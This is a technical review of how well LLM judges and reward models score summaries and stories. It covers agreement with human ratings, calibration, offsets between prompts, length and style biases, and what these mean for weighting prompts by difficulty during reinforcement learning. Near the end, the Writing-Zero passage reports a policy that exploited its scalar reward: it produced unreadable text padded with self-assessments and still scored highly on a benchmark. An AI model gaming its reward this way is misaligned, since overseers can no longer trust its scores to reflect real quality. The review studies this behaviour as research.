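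The four LLM judges followed the same pattern in English. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.65–0.74 for completeness, 0.55–0.67 for faithfulness and 0.55–0.62 for conciseness. These figures probably overstate how well the judges would score a policy's rollouts, which seldom differ as much in quality as these summaries did. One of the eight summarising systems was far worse than the rest. Only 12% of its English output was faithful, compared with 78–89% for the others, so a judge could raise its correlation just by giving that system low scores.

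*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters, singly and in combination, on several existing sets of human ratings. It measured agreement with people using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a judge orders every pair as people do and 0 when it does no better than chance.

| Summaries | Faithfulness (τ) | Coverage (τ) | Coherence (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
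| Scientific papers | −0.12 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.53 | not rated |
| Government reports | 0.00 to 0.66 | −0.31 to 0.02 | not rated |

If ties are ignored, a τ of 0.35 means a judge orders about 67% of pairs the same way humans do, and a τ of 0.05 means 52–53%. These judges were therefore moderately useful for faithfulness and coverage on Reddit posts, but nearly useless for coherence.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the government reports, which average 27,000 words, that LLM judges can't assess how well summaries cover very long documents. The evidence for this is weak, because the figures for papers and reports appear to come from ranking only 12 summarising systems by their average scores. With so few systems, random guessing would often give a τ between −0.4 and 0.4. Larger judges might also do better.

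Ranking summarisation systems is easier than judging single summaries, because errors on individual summaries partly cancel in each system's average. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), which covers press releases summarising German court rulings, a judge's ranking of ten systems had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Nguyen and colleagues report a τ of about 0.76 for fluency, which is apparently also a correlation across systems. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that agreement between judges and experts on SummEval's fluency ratings was low and sometimes negative. A difficulty weight depends on verdicts about single summaries, so a high correlation across systems is weak evidence that a judge can supply the weight.

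Automatic judges differ widely in accuracy on long summaries of many documents. Chen and colleagues' tests included literature surveys averaging nearly 29,000 tokens, which experts had ranked separately for content and structure. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ordered 78% of pairs correctly on content and 71% on structure, while GPT-5.2 ordered 33% and 42% correctly. GPT-5.2's low scores may partly reflect ties, which count as errors when the experts had a preference. A rubric raised its accuracy on structure to 72% but lowered it on content to 20%. The judges also had to choose which of two systematic reviews of medical studies showed more insight, a harder question that Qwen3-32B answered correctly 57% of the time and GPT-5.2 41%.

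Comparing an automatic judge with the average of several people may make it look closer to human performance than it is. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), an LLM judge's coverage scores correlated at 0.71 with the average of three annotators' scores, while pairs of annotators correlated at 0.72–0.78. The paper calls the judge comparable to the lower end of human agreement, but an average is less noisy than one person's scores. A fourth annotator as reliable as the other three would correlate at about 0.83 with that average.

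Automatic judges can also differ in strictness. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 Bengali summaries in which GPT-5.2 found no invented content and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found some in 25.5%. Their average coverage scores were close, at 6.5 and 6.3 out of 10. On 100 summaries where the judges differed, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2 38% of the time. If these rates held for the rollouts on one prompt, GPT-5.2's verdicts would give a pass rate of 1 and a weight of zero, while Claude's would give a pass rate of 0.745 and a weight of 0.19, more than three quarters of the maximum.

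### Errors in the human labels

Human labels for faithfulness are less strict than the usual definition, under which one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people who label a whole summary at once tend to forgive an isolated error. They had five LLM judges score every summary sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, and with its average score. The average fitted the human labels better for all five judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two.

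All five judges flagged errors in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five had flagged and found that the source didn't support 61 of them. A judge that correctly flags unsupported claims will therefore score lower against such labels, and a metric fine-tuned on them may learn to accept those claims.

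Showing annotators a model's verdict can also introduce errors into human labels. Min and colleagues asked two experts to recheck labels from an earlier benchmark, whose annotators had seen one model's verdict before giving their own. The labels were about 80% accurate, and 95% of the wrong ones matched the model's verdict. In Min and colleagues' own benchmark, annotators saw arguments for and against each sentence, and their labels were 93% accurate. A judge similar to the assisting model would have scored well on the earlier benchmark partly by repeating that model's mistakes.

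### Which qualities could have a pass mark

Faithfulness has the clearest pass mark. The 2020 instructions from Stiennon and colleagues capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if it contained any unsupported statement, however small. This standard means the same for a Reddit post as for a court ruling, as comparisons across prompts require.

If a summary fails whenever a judge flags any of its sentences, longer summaries are more likely to fail by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent. It will fail 27% of perfectly faithful three-sentence summaries and 57% of eight-sentence ones. A policy that never makes a factual error would then get weights of 0.20 and 0.25 on those prompts instead of zero. This error rate is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that their best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10–14%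 of sentences. A developer could check each flagged sentence a second time, or use the share of supported sentences as a continuous score, which doesn't fall as summaries get longer. But with a continuous score, a summary with one unsupported sentence would get partial credit instead of failing.

A developer can set a pass mark for coverage once there is a fixed list of key facts. Without a list, people agree much less. *Rating Roulette* gives an expert agreement of only 0.40 on relevance, which in SummEval means selecting the important content, compared with 0.80 on factual consistency. Writing the list still takes judgment, but a developer can make that judgment once and apply it to every rollout. Min and colleagues used language models to write and check their lists. Two experts preferred these to an earlier benchmark's lists 75% of the time, though agreement between the experts was moderate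 (κ = 0.48).

The pass mark also has to suit the length of the summary. The most complete English summaries in that benchmark, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, contained 55% of the key facts on average, so a pass mark of 80% would fail most of them. A 50-word summary of a long report can't include 20 facts, so a fixed percentage would make that prompt look hard for any policy. It might work better to require a short list of essential facts that fits within the word limit. A developer would need to use this requirement alongside the faithfulness check, because a summary that copies a few sentences from its source can be entirely faithful and still leave out the main points.

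Readability is a poor basis for difficulty weights. Stiennon and colleagues found that all their models scored highly on coherence, so most prompts would have a pass rate near 1 and almost no weight. The judges in *LLM-ReSum* were also weakest on coherence for individual summaries. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a judge meant to assess topic appeared to favour copied text because it read more smoothly. A minimum standard for readability could still screen out garbled summaries.

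Emphasis and overall quality have no natural pass mark, so a developer would have to compare each summary with a reference. A policy could then look weak on content but close to the reference on style. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people and LLM judges both rated human-written summaries above those of current models for informativeness and faithfulness, but the human advantage shrank or disappeared for coherence and conciseness. News references can also be faulty. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and found that 13 references omitted a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article.

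## Whether scores are calibrated and comparable across prompts

The agreement figures for stories and summaries mostly concern how responses to a single prompt are ranked. Difficulty weights also need scores that are comparable across prompts. If the weight is p(1 − p), the scores must also be calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of responses that score 0.8 should be good.

A scorer can rank responses correctly within each prompt but not across prompts, and it can do both without being calibrated. Adding a different offset to each prompt's scores preserves the order within prompts but can change the order across them. Squaring every probability preserves both orders but breaks calibration, since a correct 0.5 becomes 0.25. Researchers have measured all three properties, though rarely on stories.

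### Selecting the best responses from a mixed pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol, Poolwise, tests whether a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts. The model scores a pool of responses to many prompts, and the tester keeps the 30% with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. The result is the average human rating of the responses kept. Poolwise reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

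Their main experiment asks whether a reward model selects better if it learns how good the responses to each prompt are on average. It starts from a squared-error loss against human ratings. For the responses to one prompt, let e be the score minus the rating. The average of e² then splits into two parts:

average of e² = variance of e + (average score − average rating)²

The variance depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so only the last term determines the prompt's offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same model: one with the full loss, one with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and one without the last term. They trained each version on four responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested on 1,123 other prompts.

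| Model size | Prompt averages in training | Average rating of responses kept | Within-prompt accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2 |

Random selection would give 2.850, and selection by the human ratings would give 3.808. At 1.7 billion parameters, using the correct averages added 0.118 points compared with using none (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and it helped with every seed. This increased the gain over random selection by nearly a third. The version without averages was slightly better at ordering responses within prompts, so a developer who compared the two on an ordinary benchmark would choose the one that is worse at comparing prompts.

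The gap was larger in a second experiment, which compared the model with correct averages to a Bradley–Terry model. Both learned from the same preference pairs, but the model with correct averages also had the ratings. The responses it kept were rated 0.180 points higher on average. When each model instead chose the best of four responses to every prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, which is within the noise. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from comparing responses to different prompts.

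### What happens when the offset is removed

If prompt offsets were arbitrary, removing them should improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each prompt's offset as a reward model's average score on twelve machine-written reference responses. They subtracted this from the scores of the tested responses, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged.

The test used six released reward models on 378 HelpSteer prompts and on eight systems' summaries of 500 news articles. The measure for summaries is content recall, the share of a list of small facts that a summary includes.

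| Reward model | Change in helpfulness (0–4 scale) | Change in summary recall (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.333 | −0.025 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.264 | −0.052 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.150 | −0.024 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | −0.148 | −0.007 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | −0.128 | +0.003 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | −0.066 | −0.009 |

Helpfulness fell for all six models, and the 95% interval for each change was below zero. The subtraction removed between 14% and 75% of the gain from selecting by raw score rather than at random, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as judges, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. On summaries, recall fell for five of the six reward models, and the interval was below zero for four of those five.

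The loss comes from replacing good responses with worse ones. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The responses it added had an average rating of 2.65, and those it removed had an average of 3.31, so the average rating of the selection fell by half the difference, or 0.33. Selection shifted from prompts with mostly good responses to prompts with mostly poor ones.

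The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain each prompt's offset, but the offsets that trained networks learn are evidently not pure noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this almost directly by splitting the four responses to each prompt into two pairs and comparing a reward model's average score on one pair with the average human rating of the other. Across prompts, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. The correlation between human ratings of the two pairs was only slightly higher, at 0.38.

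Much of the offset is still unrelated to quality. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 45–65% of the variation in scores, compared with 26% of the variation in human ratings, or 32–55% after various allowances for noise in the ratings. On HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly vary between prompts, yet differences between prompts account for 34–64% of the variation in the six models' scores. In a further check, every released reward model gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings barely differed. A developer who used these scores to estimate difficulty would tend to overestimate the difficulty of detailed prompts.

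The useful part of the offset may also be specific to the data. When the researchers repeated the split-half test on Reddit posts, using votes as ratings, the reward models' correlations were only 0.00 to 0.09, while the correlation between votes on the two halves was 0.54. This is a harsh test, because votes depend partly on how many people saw a post, which a reward model can't infer from the text.

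The informative part of an offset is hard to separate from the rest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference average, but subtracting nothing worked best in nearly every case. Formulas that combined the raw score with the reference average gave no clear improvement either.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model from the start to give comparable scores across prompts. They collected 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations and used a language model to infer from each conversation how satisfied the user was, on a four-level scale. Their reward model was better than others at predicting whether users would react well or badly across different conversations. On HelpSteer, however, the responses it kept had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those kept by the six ordinary reward models (3.20 to 3.33). It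 also lost 0.165 points when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the reference averages.

These experiments measure the quality of responses, not how hard prompts are for a particular policy. The two are related, since a prompt is hard for a policy that mostly writes poor responses to it. But selection only requires a scorer to recognise the top 30%, while calculating p(1 − p) requires knowing the share of responses above a pass mark on every prompt, including the worst ones. The results also don't rule out using win rates against a reference, which are meant to measure how far a policy is behind another writer. Even for selection, the benefit to training is unproven. In a preliminary test, models trained on data chosen by adjusted scores performed about as well as models trained on data chosen by raw scores.

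### An earlier measurement of differences between prompts

Balashankar and colleagues showed in December 2024 that the distribution of scores varies from prompt to prompt. They trained a reward model on preferences for helpful responses, sampled 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, and plotted each score against its rank among the 100. They define a calibrated reward as a rank, so if the scores were calibrated, the points for every prompt would fall on the same straight line. On most prompts the points were far from that line, and the distance differed between prompts, so no single rescaling would have calibrated the scores for all ten.

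They describe this as miscalibration, but a scorer that gave each response its true probability of being good could also fail the test. Nearly all its scores would be close to 1 on an easy prompt and close to 0 on a hard one, so neither set would match the ranks. The measurement shows that prompts differ, but it can't separate errors in the scores from differences in difficulty.

### Measuring calibration

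The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for software-engineering agents, applies it to single outputs with a true label of good or bad. The tester sorts the outputs into bins by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share good in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. If outputs with predictions near 0.8 are good only 60% of the time, that bin contributes a gap of 0.2, in proportion to its size.

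*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, instead applies ECE to the predicted probability that one response is better than another. Peng and colleagues likewise report an ECE of 2.8% for choosing the better of two responses, after fitting two parameters to convert score gaps into probabilities. Like any comparison within a prompt, pairwise ECE does not measure how many responses are good, so only single-response ECE is relevant to the pass rate.

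*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model designed to measure absolute quality. The probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 are treated as a distribution over ratings. Training on preference pairs raises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. Another version also uses labels of bad, normal and good, which push the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively.

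On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%. The error was 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% after training with the quality labels. ECE was calculated by grouping ratings into the three levels and comparing them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

Accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9%, which alone would reduce the ECE. A scorer that was always certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which at these accuracies is 30.4%, 19.0% and 9.1%. The measured ECE was 88% of that figure for the untrained model, 56% after training on pairs and 57% with the quality labels. Training on pairs therefore made the model's confidence more realistic, while the quality labels seem to have helped mainly by raising its accuracy.

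The labels also reduced the model's accuracy at ordering RewardBench pairs, from 91.3% to 88.9%. As in the HelpSteer experiment, better absolute scores came with slightly worse ordering. The model's closest test to creative writing was role-play. A smaller version with quality labels ranked a good response first 55.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a Bradley–Terry model. That test measured only ordering, so the calibration of the role-play ratings is unknown.

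### Calibration during training

Calibration on a fixed benchmark may not last once a policy starts to change. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured it during reinforcement learning on mathematics, where they could check every answer. The judge, FxAI-DM, came from their own company, FuturixAI. It is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added component that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Here the question was whether the final answer was correct. They asked it with the options in both orders, averaged the two probabilities, and applied a Platt fit, a correction with two adjustable parameters:

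r = σ(a · log(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) + b)

Here p̄ is the averaged probability. The parameters a and b were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept fixed while Qwen3-1.7B trained for 100 steps.

The judge's ECE was 0.074 over the 25,600 answers the policy produced. An ordinary LLM judge with the same underlying model and kind of correction had an ECE of 0.141 in its own training run. The new judge underestimated the policy by 0.04 to 0.06 throughout, and the gap did not grow.

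The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on exact answers, 75.5% for the ordinary judge and 72.8% for random rewards. The difference between the two judges is within the noise, so the result doesn't show that better calibration led to a better policy. All of these runs used a single seed.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on 1,758 hard problems that the policy had initially solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these, the judge's predicted probability of a correct answer averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and its ECE was 0.11. For a prompt at those averages, the weight p(1 − p) would be 0.20 instead of 0.14, more than 40% too high. The judge could still tell correct answers from wrong ones well. Given one of each, it would score the correct one higher 89% of the time.

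A change in the share of correct answers may explain the error. In the data used for the Platt fit, 36% of answers were correct. Suppose that, among correct answers and among wrong answers, the judge's predictions are distributed the same way on hard problems as in that data. If half of the answers with a prediction of 0.5 were correct in the original data, Bayes' rule implies that only 27% of such answers would be correct on problems where 17% of all answers are correct. By the same reasoning, predictions would be too low when more than 36% of answers are correct, which fits the underestimates on the full training set.

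*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found a related problem in process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution how likely a model is to reach the right answer. Before calibration, they consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker models and harder problems. The paper attributes this to the reward models giving the same estimate regardless of which model has to finish the solution. A difficulty weight, however, needs an estimate for one particular policy. Calibrating the reward models largely removed the average error.

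Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled hard answers. They didn't test this on hard mathematics, but on programming problems, refitting with a hundred labels reduced the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

### Why a low ECE can still give poor difficulty weights

Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that always predicting the overall success rate gives an ECE of zero. If half of all stories in a pool are good, a judge that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated. It would also give every prompt the same weight.

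Errors on different prompts can cancel in the same way. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to every story on two prompts, but 90% of the stories are good on one prompt and 30% on the other. Overall, 60% are good, so the ECE is zero. The judge's predictions give both prompts a weight of 0.24, but the correct weights are 0.09 and 0.21.

Even an informative judge has a milder form of this problem. Let its average prediction be g for good responses and h for bad ones, whatever the prompt. On a prompt with pass rate p, the average prediction is then gp + h(1 − p). If the judge is calibrated over a pool with overall pass rate P, its average prediction for the pool must equal P, which gives

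q = P + k(p − P), where k = g − h

The estimate q is closer to the pool's average than the true pass rate is, so hard prompts look easier than they are and easy prompts look harder, even though the ECE is zero.

The size of k can be worked out from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad). For a calibrated judge,

k = 1 − Brier score / (P(1 − P))

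Agnihotri and Kapoor report calibration results for a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on a mixture of mathematics, science, coding and other checkable tasks. Applying σ directly to its scores gave an average prediction of 0.90, although only 47% of the responses were correct, and an ECE of 0.455. A Platt fit with 100 labels reduced the ECE to 0.073. But the Brier score was still 0.217, compared with 0.249 for always predicting 0.47, so k is only about 0.13.

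With that k, a prompt the policy never solves gets an estimate of 0.41 and one it always solves gets 0.54. Their weights are 0.24 and 0.25, though both should be zero. FxAI-DM had a Brier score of 0.184, which makes k about 0.26 and the two weights 0.23 and 0.24. These figures assume that predictions depend only on whether a response is correct. A judge that also recognised hard prompts as hard would do better, and FxAI-DM was more accurate on the policy's own mathematics answers than on this mixture. Still, the calculation shows that calibration helps little when the judge can't separate good responses from bad.

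Reversing the shrinkage would magnify random error, as the correction for false passes and failures does. The error would grow by a factor of 1/k, or nearly eight for the scalar reward model. Comparing the average prediction with the true pass rate on each prompt would be a more direct check than ECE. Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded whether each of eight answers per prompt was correct, which would allow this comparison, but they report calibration only over whole sets of problems.

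### Length and style biases

Some calibration errors come from features shared by a whole group of responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for such biases, mostly on questions with known answers. To isolate the effect of length, they had a language model expand correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from about 170 words to 480, then compared both versions with a wrong answer. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was wordy.

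Reward models also gave lower scores to hesitant answers. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They could similarly penalise fiction with a hesitant narrator, though Fein and colleagues didn't test stories.

The measure of style was how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a group of others. Across 4,800 responses to realistic requests, the absolute correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A policy's rollouts usually share a style, so this bias acts much like a prompt offset. In the normal example used earlier, a bonus of half a standard deviation would make a true pass rate of 0.07 look like 0.16 and raise the weight from 0.06 to 0.13.

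A length bias probably affects some prompts more than others, because responses can range from a haiku to a 3,000-word story. A reward model that penalises wordiness could make every long-form prompt look hard. Length bias can also distort changes in scores over time. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the policy's average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, apparently because longer reasoning helped. A length-biased scorer would have scored the longer answers differently, whether or not they had improved.

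However, response length doesn't explain most of the differences in scores between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted the scores on HelpSteer2 for length, the share of score variation that was between prompts fell by at most 5 percentage points for any of the six reward models.

Fein and colleagues reduced some biases in reward models without retraining. They averaged a model's internal activations for long answers and for short ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. On a set of general requests, this cut the average correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, while accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. They classify style bias as too entangled with other features for this correction. The length test compared responses to the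 same prompt, so it doesn't show whether the correction would also make scores comparable between long and short tasks.

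## Training writers and summarisers on learned rewards

A reward model that ranks a fixed set of stories well can still train a poor writer, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the model overrates. Researchers test for this by comparing a policy trained on learned scores with one trained another way. If the judge has the same biases as the reward model, it may score the policy trained on that model higher even when its writing is no better.

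### Noisy scores and flipped verdicts

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using scores from a scalar reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each rollout's score by the share of the other rollouts that differ from it in meaning, according to a trained classifier. The baseline was GRPO on the scores alone. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the outputs. Both are general language models from other developers, so they don't closely resemble the reward model.

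GRPO raised the smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, from 31.9% to 48.7%, and DARLING raised it to 55.2%. On a creative-writing test, the original model had a rating of 636, compared with 659 after GRPO and 905 after DARLING. GRPO also reduced the average number of distinct responses to the same prompt from 5.3 to 2.1, while DARLING kept it at 5.5. This loss of variety under GRPO is a problem when prompts are weighted by reward variance, since near-identical stories get near-identical scores and a prompt can lose weight just because the policy's stories have become more alike.

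A further experiment removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As derived earlier, this division magnifies scoring errors when the true differences are small. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length, and the Arena-Hard figures cover its creative-writing prompts.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division (%) | AlpacaEval, without (%) | Arena-Hard, with division (%) | Arena-Hard, without (%) |
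|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Reward model × variety of wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Reward model × variety of meaning (DARLING) | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons, and the one loss is well within the margin of error. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that removing it made little difference in mathematics with exact 0/1 rewards. This pattern fits the noise explanation, although the two settings also differ in task and model. Removing the division also gives more influence to prompts whose learned scores are widely spread, so the experiment is a rough test of weighting prompts by that spread, with a favourable result.

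Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, deliberately added noise to exact rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO is derived, and reversed the reward for every rollout on a random share of the questions. With correct rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, measured by an exact check of final answers, rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9%. It reached 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, but training collapsed at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of noise.

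Much of this gain didn't depend on correct verdicts. When the researchers ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases such as "first, I need to", accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the reasoning grew too long to finish. Rewarding correct answers therefore added only about 5.6 points to the peak, and the 40% noise lowered it by 3.8 points. The experiment also reveals little about difficulty weights, because reversing every verdict on a prompt turns a pass rate of p into 1 − p, which leaves p(1 − p) unchanged.

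In their second experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Lv and colleagues trained the same policy on open-ended requests with three versions of one reward model, whose accuracies were 85%, 75% and 65%. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies on 200 requests, rather than their best reward model, because a policy could have learned to exploit that model's preferences. Human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4o. The policy trained on the 85% model beat the one trained on the 65% model by a net 25 percentage points. Its net lead over the one trained on the 75% model was 4 points, which is within the noise.

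Difficulty weights would be more sensitive to the drop in accuracy from 85% to 75%. If errors were equally common in both directions and on every prompt, a prompt that never gets a good response would have a weight of 0.13 with the 85% model and 0.19 with the 75% model, against a maximum of 0.25.

The 65% model may also have done badly because its scores clustered near 0.5, with a variance of 0.07, compared with 0.12 and 0.19 for the other two. Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of variance. But adding a small bonus for the stock phrases to the model's low scores cut the deficit from 25 points to 8 without increasing the variance, so the narrow spread can't be the whole explanation.

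### Why accuracy is not enough

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a narrow spread of scores slows training however accurate the scores are. Let v̄ be the reward variance of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time t that training needs to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ C · v̄^(−1/3)

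where C depends on the size of the increase, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the maximum length of a response and the network. Dividing the variance by 8 doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score.

If all the probable rollouts score about the same, their advantages are close to zero and so is the gradient. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also prove that the higher derivatives are small, which keeps the parameters from moving fast. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

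A second theorem shows that a more accurate reward model does not always train a policy faster. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can give all the likely responses such similar scores that training takes arbitrarily long. A model that ranks almost everything wrongly, but gives one good response a far higher score than the rest, could train the policy quickly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response.

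To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on general requests. They used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgment, both to label the preference pairs for training the other reward models and to score the finished policies. The first three reward models below differ in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) |
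|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations appear to be based on only six reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

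High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, and training on it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, and ArmoRM's score did not rise to match. With longer training, ArmoRM's score also levelled off sooner under a learned reward and could start to fall.

The reward model in the third row of the table was right on 76.2% of pairs from other models but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it was used to train. This supports the earlier worry about published accuracies.

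For difficulty weighting, the theorem gives a reason to spend less computing time on prompts with low reward variance, because the policy will learn little from them. Low variance doesn't mean that the policy has mastered these prompts, since the stories may all be bad.

### Rewards for creative writing

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to compare two continuations of a story, using more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. They first trained the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning on about 1,400 of these pairs, then used reinforcement learning on the rest and on pairs on which several language models agreed. The model matched the screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a scalar Bradley–Terry model.

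The researchers then used this model to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer. For each prompt, they picked one rollout at random as a reference, then gave +1 to each rollout the model preferred to it and −1 to the others. Human annotators compared the results, so the evaluation did not rely on the reward model. When only the reward differed, the policy trained on the generative model beat the one trained on the scalar model 62.7% of the time.

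Li, Lei and colleagues attribute the result to the generative model's written reasoning. But their scalar model was barely better than chance, so the result mainly shows that a reward model with some ability to judge stories trains a better writer than one with almost none. *LitBench*'s scalar model, trained on far more data, matched the preferences of *LitBench*'s own readers much more often.

The same system uses a method similar to difficulty weighting. It halves the reward for successful responses whose wording the policy was confident in, and increases the reward by half for unconfident successes and confident failures. The full system won 58.9% of comparisons with a version that weighted all responses equally. This result is encouraging, but the weight depends on the policy's confidence in one response, not on how often the policy succeeds at the prompt.

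Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, got a better policy from a less accurate reward model. On two sets of Chinese writing pairs, their scalar model was right 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, and their generative model, which compares two texts, was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time. They used each to train Qwen3-32B-Base, which initially scored 1.23 on their own writing test. Training with the scalar reward raised the score to 2.83, and training with the generative reward raised it to 3.84. Another scalar reward model, trained on human judgments of responses to the test prompts, did the scoring. Its design was closer to the scalar reward's, so shared design doesn't explain the generative reward's higher score.

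The scalar-trained policy learned to exploit its reward. Early in training, its responses became largely unreadable, and its passages explaining how well it had met the request were about seven times as long as the other policy's. Yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, while the readable policy scored 8.29.

The difference was much smaller when the starting model had already had supervised training. The table shows how people in the two studies judged the policies trained on generative rewards.

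| Study | Compared with | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lei and colleagues | Supervised model | 72.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | Standard GRPO on a scalar reward | 66.8 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
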